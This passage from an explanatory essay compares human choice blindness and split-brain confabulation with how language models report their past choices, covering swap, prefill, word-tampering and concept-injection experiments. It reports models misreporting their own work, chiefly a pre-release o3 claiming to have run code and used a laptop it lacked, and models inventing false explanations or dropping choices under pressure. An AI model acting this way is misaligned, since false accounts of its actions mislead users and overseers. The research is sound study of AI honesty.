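Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then used a computer to look for subtler differences. They repeated the face experiment with 80 people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps, and analyzed 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. The short explanations averaged 20 words. The long ones, during which the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions for up to a minute, averaged 97 words. The table shows some of the results for the long explanations, as percentages of all words.

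| Type of word | Real choice | Swapped choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think" | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Nouns | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Positive adjectives | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Negative adjectives | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| First-person pronouns | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Third-person pronouns | 10.8 | 11.2 |

Hedges are a sign of uncertainty, nouns are a sign of specific detail, and adjectives are a sign of emotion. The researchers also compared pauses, laughter, length, complexity and words that tend to mark lies. Only the differences in nouns and positive adjectives looked statistically significant. Neither difference appeared in the short explanations or in those from 2005, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for more than 30 comparisons.

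Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, but the same methods were sensitive enough to detect more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations. Lies are slightly easier to tell from the truth. Software that analyzes only wording can identify them about 60 to 65% of the time.

Listeners therefore have almost no way to tell from the wording of one of these explanations whether the speaker made the choice she is explaining. We usually trust explanations that are detailed, warm and confident, but here those qualities were about as common when the speaker had not made the choice as when she had. The same caution applies to a language model's explanations.

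Choice blindness does not prove that people also make up their reasons for real choices. Someone who remembers a reason and someone who invents one may use the same words. For Johansson and colleagues, the idea that explanations of real choices contain a lot of confabulation is a hypothesis that needs more testing.

Some participants, like the imagined customer Swati, probably took the question as a request for good reasons and described what was attractive about the face in their hands. This might be another reason the explanations sound alike. But 41% of the short explanations for swapped choices, and 32% of those for real choices, compared the two faces in the past tense. These participants seem to have been trying to say why they had preferred one face to the other.

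### Jam, tea and police line-ups

In a commentary, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people don't much care which of two strangers is more attractive, and might keep better track of choices that matter to them. Johansson and colleagues replied with results from a supermarket, where they had asked shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and pick a favorite. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to sample what they believed was their favorite again and explain the choice.

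Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Some of the pairs were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or mango tea and tea that smelled of licorice. Even with these, shoppers noticed no more than a fifth of the switches immediately and fewer than half in total.

*This is the person you selected* (2014) describes a field study of eyewitness line-ups, where the choice matters more than a preference between jams. Of the pedestrians who took part, 68.3% did not immediately report that the person presented as their choice was someone else, and 39.8% still had not noticed when they answered a questionnaire afterward. People who had identified the right person were more likely to realize later that a swap had taken place, which suggests that a good memory of the original helps in detecting a swap.

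### Moral and political opinions

Choice blindness also affects opinions people held before entering the laboratory. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that when researchers secretly altered people's answers about moral and political issues, people noticed 33 to 50% of the changes at once. That is well above the rate for faces, but many people still defended the opposite of what they had just said.

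The largest of these experiments took place in Buenos Aires shortly before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, had magicians approach people with a questionnaire of 12 political statements. While each of the 56 participants filled it in, the magician prepared a second copy with some answers reversed, then switched the two. Participants noticed something wrong with 53 of the 131 reversed answers they had to justify (40%). The more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice, and the detection rate was about 26 percentage points higher for the strongest opinions than for the mildest.

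Another 3,106 people completed an online version, 2,472 of them in the group whose answers the researchers altered. Each person in this group reviewed four answers, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. The researchers counted an alteration as detected if the person wanted to change the answer. By this measure, people missed 55% of the 4,848 alterations.

That figure is only a rough measure of blindness. The scale ran from 0 to 100, and the software moved every altered answer to either 40 or 60. Someone who had answered 55 would see 40, and might notice the change but not care. Others may have wanted to change an answer because they had reconsidered the question, without noticing the alteration.

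People were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, since the altered answers seem to have bothered people who did not object to them. But the alterations also made strong opinions look mild. A person who had answered 95 and then saw 40 may have expressed less confidence because a position near the middle sounds less certain.

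### Preferences that follow the swap

Wu cites work by Johansson and others in which people who had been given the wrong face went on to favor it in later choices. Someone who accepts the dark-haired woman as their choice, praises her hair and picks her again may by then really prefer her, so an explanation that was false for the first choice can be true for the second. Asking people to choose again is therefore a poor way to check whether their first explanation was right.

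Wilson and Dunn described a similar effect of analyzing one's reasons, but after a swap the change may come from believing one made the choice, from explaining it, or from both.

Votes seem harder to move than preferences for faces. In Sweden, reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. In Argentina, researchers told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed, but none of those interviewed in person switched candidates. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, and others said the questions had missed what they really believed. Online, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

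### Annotators who praise the wrong AI reply

Wu tested whether annotators, the people whose preferences developers use to train language models, would notice when a reply they had rejected was presented as their choice. Each of 50 annotators compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After some of the choices, Wu showed the annotator one reply on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. For four of the pairs, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

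The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One annotator had picked a reply that explained the name "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other reply in its place, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

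Wu had language models compare each explanation with both replies, without telling them whether the annotator had noticed the swap, and then checked the results by hand. Some explanations drew on the swapped reply, as in the Lucifer example. Others drew on the original reply, so the annotator still had some memory of it. A third group was too vague to trace to either. This matches the mixture of reasons people gave for their choices of faces.

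The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. The study counted a swap as noticed only if the annotator's written explanation objected that she had not chosen that reply, and nobody had asked her to check. About 40% of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them had not objected to any swap in their explanations but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward.

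Many of the preferences may also have been weak. The annotators agreed with the existing human judgments of the same replies only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also had to explain their choice from memory, because they could not see the two replies side by side at that point.

Wu argues that for training a model it makes no difference whether annotators miss a swap or keep quiet about it, because the developer receives the same data. Wu is right about the data. The result also means that a developer cannot confirm a judgment by asking for a written reason, since annotators often write one for the reply they rejected after a swap. But ordinary annotation involves no secret swaps, so the result does not mean that 91% of human judgments are wrong.

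### Did people really miss the swaps?

Moore and Haggard raised the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to mention them. Johansson and colleagues replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested by then were astonished to learn of the trick. It would also be odd for people to notice a swap, hide it, and then claim that they would have noticed one. Tests of how compliant people are, or how much they want approval, have also not predicted who misses swaps.

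A more plausible version of the objection is that participants trust the experimenter. Someone who points at a photograph and immediately receives a different one could conclude either that the card changed in the experimenter's hands or that she has misremembered her choice. She has no reason to expect a trick, so she may sensibly doubt her memory. In Buenos Aires, everyone who noticed a wrong answer in person took it for their own mistake. Johansson and colleagues expect that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had known to look for them.

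Newer evidence suggests that people often know more than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) describes two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures on a screen while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants saw the picture presented as their choice for five seconds before explaining why they chose it. For eight of the 30 choices, the researchers swapped in a picture the participant had not chosen. After the experiment, participants learned about the swaps and tried to identify them.

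Participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials, whether or not they reported the swap. Some also admitted afterward that they had noticed swaps without saying so. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the mismatch but hesitate to report it.

This is good evidence that some people who seem blind to a swap notice it and say nothing. It does not show that all of them do, because a person's pupils may widen when her brain registers an unexpected picture, even if she still consciously believes that she chose it. The experiment also used more swaps than the card trick and gave people longer to look, both of which should make swaps easier to notice.

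Grassi and colleagues also found that people noticed and reported more swaps when other people had rated the two pictures further apart in beauty. This is compatible with the card experiment, in which the similarity of the faces made no difference. That experiment varied how alike the faces looked, and two faces can look quite different and be equally attractive. A person who barely prefers one option has little reason to object when she gets the other. But weak preferences cannot explain every accepted swap, since many people also accepted reversed answers on political issues in the middle of a heated election.

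### Remembering the choice with help

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tried to improve people's reports rather than test what they withheld. They repeated the card experiment with unlimited time to choose. After two of the three swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. After the remaining swap, he handed over the photograph face down and guided the person through an interview about the choice.

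The interviewer asked the participant to recall what she had seen, heard and felt at the moment of choosing. When she began to justify her choice or talk about her taste in general, he brought her back to that moment. He asked how she had made the choice only once she seemed absorbed in the memory.

After the interview, people detected 80% of the swaps. Without it, they detected about as few as the original participants, who noticed 36% when they had unlimited time. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right help.

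The result clearly shows that people often still remember which face they chose. It is weaker evidence that they can observe why they chose it. The photograph lay face down during the interview, so participants described their choice before the wrong face could interfere with their memory. They had also spent time recalling the original face in detail, which would help them notice a different one even if they had described their reasons incorrectly. A fairer test of causal reports would influence the choice with a hidden cause, such as position, and check whether people mention it after a guided interview.

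### Keeping track and giving reasons

In choice blindness, people lose track of what they chose and readily produce reasons for whatever they seem to have chosen. These don't always occur together, since the stocking shoppers gave reasons for their choice but knew which pair they had picked.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, produced the opposite error to choice blindness. People rejected an outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through the wrong movement. They were very confident that the outcome was wrong, and the mistake changed their later preferences. People may therefore judge whether they got what they chose partly by whether their action went as planned. In the card trick, the action does go as planned, since the participant points at a photograph and the experimenter hands one over. This may help explain why so few people object.

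A language model could easily have one of these weaknesses without the other. If its earlier answer is still in the context window, it can look up what it chose. Wu also tried swaps on language models, and many of them caught nearly all of the swaps when they could reread their own reasoning. But a record of a choice doesn't establish the reason for it, so a model that catches every swap may still give a false explanation for the choices it did make.

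## Swapped answers and the memory of past choices in language models

Participants in the card trick could compare the picture in their hands only with their memory of the one they had chosen, but a language model can usually reread its choice word for word. How well choice blindness predicts a model's behavior therefore depends on what record of a past choice the model still has when someone asks about it.

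### What remains of a past choice

A model's main record of its past choices is the transcript in the context window. As long as the conversation fits, the model can read every earlier turn in its original wording, though it may overlook something in a long conversation.

The software also stores some of the activations it computed for that text so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. These activations can contain information that is not in the text, such as a topic the model was about to bring up. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept only into the stored activations for the first turn of a conversation, and the open model Qwen-32B could sometimes detect the injection afterward.

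A language model starts a new conversation with nothing from earlier ones unless someone puts saved notes or a transcript in its context window, because chatting does not normally change its weights. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant on Monday, and a manager asks why in a new conversation on Tuesday. The model can reread the application and guess at the reason, as any other reader could, but it has no record of Monday's decision.

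Part of the record of a model's past choices can also disappear during a conversation. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat services discard a model's reasoning text between turns. The model then sees its earlier answer without the reasoning that led to it, and the user may not know the reasoning is missing.

Human episodic memory (memory for particular events in one's own life) loses and distorts details, but it persists between conversations and tends to leave traces. After 34.5% of the swaps in Wu's experiment, the annotator did not object but gave an explanation that drew on the reply she had actually chosen. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped reply. Each piece of a model's record, by contrast, is either there in full or gone.

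### A secret choice that nobody made

A person asked to think of a number and keep it secret can hold one in mind, but a model that replies only "done" may not have chosen anything. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this in September on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed each model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which one it had chosen.

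Every run had exactly the same text up to that question, so the model was in the same state each time. Yet its answers were spread across the ten options. If it names option 3 in one run and option 7 in another, it cannot have been holding 3 in the first run and 7 in the second. The answers differed because the software picked the final answer's token partly at random, so the model only made the choice when it answered, though it reported the choice as a past one.

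The models reliably kept to a secret choice when the context window contained it. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When asked for the item that the number referred to, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option and then wrote the result into the conversation, the model's later answers matched the pick about 99% of the time.

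His argument rules out a hidden choice that differs from run to run, but it allows for a standing preference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "think of a food" and asked it to explain why its choice was interesting. The post-trained version settled on the same few topics far more consistently than the version with only pretraining. A model with such a strong preference has its answer, in a sense, before it writes anything, but it would have the same answer in every conversation.

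A model that has only the transcript cannot reliably do a task that requires keeping a secret, such as hosting Hangman. The host thinks of a word, and the player guesses letters. Suppose the board shows a four-letter word with "a" second and "e" last, so the word could be "game" or "cake". The player guesses "m". The right reply is yes for "game" and no for "cake", but the transcript is the same either way, so the model's probability of saying yes is the same for both words. Baldelli and colleagues prove this more generally. A host could avoid this problem by always thinking of the same word, but it would then be very predictable.

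They also tested models by splitting a game of Hangman into several copies partway through. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was some other word that fitted the board. Regardless of size, ordinary chat models failed to keep to a single word across the copies. They found the same failure in the public chat services running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also appeared in a more serious use, when a model played a patient with a hidden illness for a student to diagnose.

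The models became consistent when the researchers gave them private notes that came back at every turn. They could therefore play the game, but had lacked somewhere to keep the word. This failure is closer to that of an amnesic patient who answers a question about yesterday with an event that never happened. It has no counterpart in choice blindness, because participants in those studies did make a choice before someone swapped it.

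### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu ran a version of the choice-blindness experiment on 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. He published the results in March 2026, and none of the strongest models of late 2026 was among them. Each model judged 200 pairs of AI replies in three steps:

1. The model read two replies, chose one and explained why.
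2. The next message calmly thanked it for preferring the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger.
3. Another model classified the response as correcting the mistake or accepting it.

Each model's first answer stayed in its context window throughout. Nine of the 15 models accepted the false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. Human annotators, who could not look back at their choice, did not challenge 91% of swaps.

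When a model accepted a false account of its choice, it could respond much like a person. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false accounts. In the remaining case, it had chosen Response B and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for addressing the request directly and complained that B was confusing. Unlike a person holding the wrong photograph, the model could still read its earlier criticism of A.

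Participants in the card trick held the wrong picture, which was apparently solid evidence of what they had chosen. But in Wu's model test, the only evidence that the model had chosen the other reply was the user's statement, and the transcript contradicted it. A model that went along with the user may have lost track of its choice, but it may also have deferred to the user or simply answered the question of what made the other reply stronger.

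Wu then had the models state their choice in the first turn without giving reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six stayed nearly perfect. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning makes blindness rise from near zero to over 50%, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of the models as a group.

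He concludes that some models detect a false account only by shallow matching against their earlier text. The data don't settle this, because the first turn still contained the letter of the chosen reply, and a model that only matched text could have detected the error from that letter alone. In the four models that changed, having argued for a choice seems to have mattered more than having stated it. Perhaps a model that has given only a letter has little to contradict when a user asks it to argue for the other side.

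Wu also reports that models accepted the false account more often when their preference was weak, which would match the human results. But he counted a preference as weak if human annotators had favored the other reply. This measures whether the model agreed with the annotators, and a model can strongly prefer a reply they didn't favor.

In a third condition, the user correctly named the model's choice, then said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Thirteen models provided usable data, because a coding error spoiled this condition for the other two. The median model abandoned its choice in 91.4% of trials. The models had not forgotten their choices, and changing one's mind is not misreporting the past. The result shows that being able to look up a choice does not stop a model from abandoning it, for reasons that have more to do with training than with memory.

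Showing a model its first answer can also make it more confident in that answer and less likely to change it, even after it receives opposing advice (Kumaran et al., 2025, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*). The effect was about as large for questions about invented cities, where the prompt contained all the relevant facts. Similarly, a person who mistakenly believes she chose a face can keep preferring it, although the model had really made the choice it was shown.

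The card trick changes the evidence of what a person chose, so a closer imitation would change the transcript. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) inserted an earlier turn that defended the opposite of the model's usual preference. In 28% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but still identified the inserted turn as its own. Models seem no better at spotting changes to their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that four open models detected changes only modestly better than chance, even after a warning.

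### A word replaced in mid-sentence

Researchers can also tamper with an answer while the model is writing it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) did this in August to 19 open models with roughly 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered simple factual questions, such as how many days there are in a week. Whenever it wrote "the", the software replaced the word with an unrelated one, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each model completed 10,100 trials, combining 100 questions with 101 replacement words.

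Cetoli looked for a reaction in the models' probabilities as well as in their words. For the probabilities he used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a token is:

*surprisal = −ln(probability the model gave the token)*

A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of about 0.7 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of about 4.6. The models always wrote the token to which they assigned the highest probability, so a rise in surprisal means that their predictions had become less certain.

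Average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than in an untouched answer for all 19 models. The rise ranged from 0.06 nats for Gemma 4 26B to 0.54 nats for gpt-oss-20B. A rise of 0.54 nats means the model typically gave its next tokens a little under 60% of the probability it would otherwise have given.

Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or overly focused on the odd word, though many of these still contained the right answer. Between 1% and 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place, and fewer than 0.1% included a statement that a word had replaced another.

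Models that did comment on the odd word usually invented an innocent cause. Gemma 3 27B said "scarf" was an attempt to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for "rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5-14B called "doormat" a typo in the user's question, although the word did not appear there. People do something similar, as when the participants in Buenos Aires blamed themselves for the altered answers they noticed.

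The rise in surprisal may be comparable to the widening pupils of people who do not report a swap, since in both cases a measurable reaction occurs without a matching report. The size of the rise does not predict how often a model remarks on the odd word. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on it in 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in 46% after a rise of only 0.18.

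However, higher surprisal is weak evidence that a model has noticed tampering. Any system that predicts text should become less certain after reading "canoe" where "the" belongs, no matter who wrote it. Cetoli also compared the surprisal of the tokens after each swap with the average for a whole untouched answer. Words that follow "the" may be harder to predict than average, which could explain part of the rise. He acknowledges that a more thorough test would have continued the unaltered sentence from the same point.

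The very small number of correct explanations is also weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Nobody had told the models that someone might alter their words, so a typo was a sensible guess. The software also kept replacing "the" in whatever the models wrote about the problem. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote about "a small typo in" its list of weekdays, the software changed the next word to "hammock". Even a model that had correctly identified the cause would have had trouble explaining it. The tests also left out the most capable models, and several of the models tested ran in compressed form.

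The false explanations are still informative. The odd word was visible in the text, so the models that commented on it were right about what the text contained but wrong about how the word got there. The explanation "I was trying to be playful", for example, attributes the word to an intention the model did not have.

### Checking a word against an earlier intention

Some models can use more than the visible text to decide whether a word was their own. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a prefill, which is text that someone else places in a model's reply as if the model had written it. The basic procedure had three steps:

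1. The prompt showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind.
2. Lindsey filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. He asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

The model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with concept injection, adding the pattern for "bread" to the activations for the original sentence, before the point where the word appeared. The model was then more likely to accept "bread" as intentional. The transcript was the same in both versions, so the activations must have made the difference.

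Two controls make the result more convincing. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the model was not accepting the word merely because an injection had disturbed its activations. Injecting "bread" while the model was reading the question about whether it meant to say the word did not have the effect either, so the concept had to be present before the reply, where a real intention would have been.

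Lindsey considers two ways a model could judge whether a word was its own. It could reread the prompt and work out what it would have said, or it could check its earlier activations for what it had been about to say. The injection changed only the earlier activations, so its success suggests that the model relies at least partly on them. He tested 50 combinations of sentence and word on each of several Claude models. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, and weaker in many of the others.

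The card trick used to show choice blindness changes the outcome without changing the person's intention. The injection does the reverse, altering the model's stored intention to match the existing outcome. The model's answer is wrong because it relies on a real internal record that is false. The model then behaves much like a participant holding the wrong photograph. After accepting "bread" as its own, Opus 4.1 made up a story about why the word had come to mind, though in one example the story was so strange that the model backed away from it.

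Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to think of a food, began its reply with "Haggis is", and then asked it whether someone else had written that opening. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected such openings, it gave the correct answer a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas they tried, replacing the activations could also make the model deny having written an answer it had written freely, though the effect depended on when they made the replacement.

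The replacement worked even when made after the reply was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its words with its intention only when asked, rather than simply recalling an earlier judgment that the reply was wrong.

The verdict also did not depend on the model's internal signal of surprise. It stayed the same when the researchers transferred only the part of the change related to surprise, but flipped when they transferred the rest. If other models work this way, it would help explain Cetoli's results, because an unexpected word could disrupt a model without the model being able to use that reaction when it explains the word.

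Neither experiment shows a general ability to inspect past thoughts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* warns that models in a related task may only be detecting that something is unusual, because they often mistook an odd prompt for an injection. The question about "bread" is also easy, since a model only has to compare the word it expected with the word that appeared. A stored expectation of "bread" doesn't record why that word was likely, so the model can still invent the explanations that follow.

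### Actions that never took place

Models also describe past actions they never took. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some. In one conversation it gave a large number that it said was prime and described the program it claimed to have used to find and check it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

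The copying error is a secondary confabulation, like the adoption story Henry told to defend his claim about a four-month marriage. The mention of the laptop resembles Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud. A person might normally use a laptop or read aloud when doing the job, but neither was available to the model.

Transluce suggested that missing reasoning might be part of the cause. OpenAI's reasoning models wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, but the service removed it before the next turn. A user who asked how the model had found its prime number was asking about text the model could no longer read. The honest answer would have been "I don't know", but the model may have produced the most plausible history for the answer it could still see.

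This would fit the Hangman results, where losing private text between turns made models contradict themselves. Transluce also found invented actions more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in OpenAI's other models. But the two groups differ in training as well as in what the service deletes, and Transluce suggested other possible causes, such as training that rewards correct answers without checking how the model describes its work. Missing reasoning also cannot explain an action that a model invents in the same reply as its answer, when it can still read its chain of thought. Asking the same follow-up question with the earlier reasoning kept and with it removed would test whether the deletion contributes.

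### With and without the record

Human choice blindness poorly predicts how models behave when the transcript is intact. Most of Wu's models defended almost none of the choices falsely attributed to them, whereas the human results suggest they would defend most. Even the models that accepted false choices more often had their real choice in the transcript, so forgetting doesn't explain their mistakes.

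The human results should predict a model's behavior better when the record of its choice is gone, for example after a new conversation starts or earlier reasoning is removed. The model then has to rely on what the user tells it and what seems plausible, much like someone who trusts the card in her hand over a doubtful memory. But a model can make the same choice again, which people mostly cannot do. If the two replies are still in the context window and the software always picks the most probable token, the model will probably prefer the same reply as before. It could then reject a false account of its choice without remembering the original one.

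Two modified versions of Wu's experiment could test this. One would delete the model's first answer but keep the two replies, and the other would delete the replies too. We expect many models would detect the false account in the first version. In the second, they could only accept it or report that they had no record, as amnesic patients with intact frontal lobes admit that they cannot remember.

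Questions about process are different, because the transcript may never have contained the answer. A model judge can look up which story it chose and that the story was labeled as human-written, but not whether the label swayed it. Shkolnikov's guessing game shows that even a perfect record of the choice helps little. The software picked one of the ten options partly at random and wrote it into the conversation, and he then asked the models to explain the choice. Their explanations changed to fit whichever option had been picked. When the prompt had also supplied a reason, they gave that reason instead.

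## The split-brain interpreter and the search for an equivalent in AI models

Nisbett and Wilson had to infer that shoppers lacked access to the causes of their choices. With a split-brain patient, an experimenter can control that access by showing an instruction only to the half of the brain that does not speak. After the patient acts on the instruction, the experimenter asks for a spoken explanation. The answers led the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga to propose that one part of the brain specializes in explaining what the rest does. If language models had a part like this, researchers could work out what information reaches it and predict which explanations would fail.

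### The surgery and the trials

The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibers that joins the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it as a last resort to treat severe epilepsy. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, describe patients who converse and move normally after the surgery, keep their friends, and in many cases hold jobs. The patients say they feel no different.

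The effects appear only under special conditions. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. Experimenters ask the patient to look at a dot, and then they flash a picture on one side of it, too briefly for the eyes to move there. In most people the left hemisphere produces speech, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. A patient therefore usually cannot name a picture flashed on the left, but can often point to a matching one with the left hand.

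Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known trial in their book *The Integrated Mind* (1978). It involved a teenage patient known as P.S.:

1. They flashed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere.
2. He picked related pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel.
3. They asked him why. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

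The shovel matched the snow scene, which P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had not seen. That hemisphere had been shown the claw, and P.S. could now see that he was pointing at a shovel, so the chicken shed in his explanation connected the claw to the shovel.

In other trials the experimenters flashed a command to the right hemisphere. A patient who received "walk" got up and said he was going to get a Coke. A patient who received "laugh" laughed and said that the experimenters had a funny way of making a living. Marinsek and Gazzaniga also describe a patient who stood up on command and explained that he was thirsty, and another who received "smile" in the right hemisphere and "face" in the left, drew a smiling face, and asked who would want a sad one.

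### What the interpreter receives, produces and lacks

Marinsek and Gazzaniga define the interpreter as a cognitive module, rooted in the left hemisphere, that creates causal explanations. In a split-brain patient, the hypothesis comes to this:

- **It receives** what the left hemisphere perceives and remembers, including the sight and feel of the patient's own actions, whichever hemisphere started them.
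- **It produces** a plausible reason for those actions, usually one on which the patient meant to do them.
- **It lacks** whatever only the right hemisphere saw, along with the right hemisphere's thoughts, intentions and desires. It also seems to lack any warning that something is missing, since patients answer without hesitation.

Split-brain studies give a sharper prediction than the stocking study does. Before asking patients to explain an action, we know that their explanation should be wrong if the action's cause reached only the right hemisphere. We also know that the wrong explanation will draw only on information available to the left hemisphere.

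Gazzaniga also credits the interpreter with making patients feel like one person in control of one body. After the right hemisphere of a patient called L.B. gave three pictures in a row a thumbs-down, an experimenter questioned the last rating. L.B. remarked that he must be antisocial, rather than that his right hemisphere was in a bad mood. But this sense of control can fail. One of the first patients reported pulling her dress on with one hand and off with the other. She admitted she could not direct her left side properly but blamed its muscles.

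### Doubts about the human evidence

The famous trials involved very few people, all with severe epilepsy that may have changed how their brains developed. Trials with printed commands also require a right hemisphere that can read, and most of these patients didn't have one. P.S. could even spell with his right hemisphere, so his results are weak evidence of what a typical one does.

Bortolotti's reading of Swati, the customer who hears "why?" as a request for a good reason, could also apply to the chicken-shed answer. P.S. may just have been looking for a link between a shovel and a chicken. The answers about the commands are harder to explain this way, because a man who says he stood up because he was thirsty is describing a motive.

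In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the standard account of what the surgery does. Their two patients noticed pictures anywhere in the visual field and identified them well above chance, whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. But they could not compare a picture on one side with one on the other. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness. Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements the other has started. Other researchers pointed to deeper connections that the surgery leaves intact.

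The dispute matters because the interpreter hypothesis assumes that the speaking hemisphere doesn't know what the other hemisphere saw. If a little information crosses between them, experimenters have to check in each trial what the patient could have known. Some leakage would not make the explanations right, though, since a patient who half knew about the snow and still talked about a chicken shed would be just as wrong.

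The right hemisphere also seems able to report on itself. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga had P.S. answer questions, shown only to his right hemisphere, by arranging Scrabble tiles. He spelled his own name and his girlfriend's, gave his mood as "good", and gave the job he wanted as "automobile race". He routinely said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. When he pointed to ratings of how much he liked various words, the two hemispheres' ratings agreed on 12 of 16. When he rated how good or bad words were, six of the 12 ratings differed between hemispheres by at least four points on a seven-point scale.

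Marinsek and Gazzaniga acknowledge that some such answers could be learned associations, but they doubt that this explains the spelling. All of these answers were content reports, and nobody asked the right hemisphere why P.S. wanted to race cars. The evidence therefore counts against treating the interpreter as the only source of self-reports, but not against Gazzaniga's narrower claim about causal explanations.

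The weakest step in the argument is generalizing from split-brain patients to everyone else. Gazzaniga believes that the interpreter also works in intact brains, where it produces spurious explanations of things like bodily arousal. But an intact callosum could carry the information that a patient's interpreter lacks. The patient studies show that a brain can produce a confident explanation without access to the real cause, but not how often intact brains do this or which causes their interpreters would miss.

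### Two things a model may lack

A language model may have no dedicated part that explains the rest of the network. It produces an explanation with the same token-by-token process it used for the answer. Without a dedicated part, researchers cannot predict failures by listing the inputs that part receives. They have to test, for each kind of question, whether the relevant information affects the report. The same model could be reliable about one kind of internal state and unreliable about another.

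Models may also lack a shared layout. Speech depends on the left hemisphere in the great majority of people, so a result from one patient can be evidence about the next. Developers build models with different numbers of layers and train them on different data, so a part that researchers find in one model may be elsewhere in another, or missing. Without a shared layout, researchers would have to repeat each experiment on every new model.

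Whether models contain an explaining part is independent of whether they fail in similar ways. Even if every model had such a part, it could receive different inputs in each model, and we could then learn little about one model's errors from another's. Models without this part could still fail in similar ways because they learned from similar text.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To find out whether information about an internal state reaches a report, researchers need to know what the state is. Concept injection solves this problem by creating the state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey did this in four steps:

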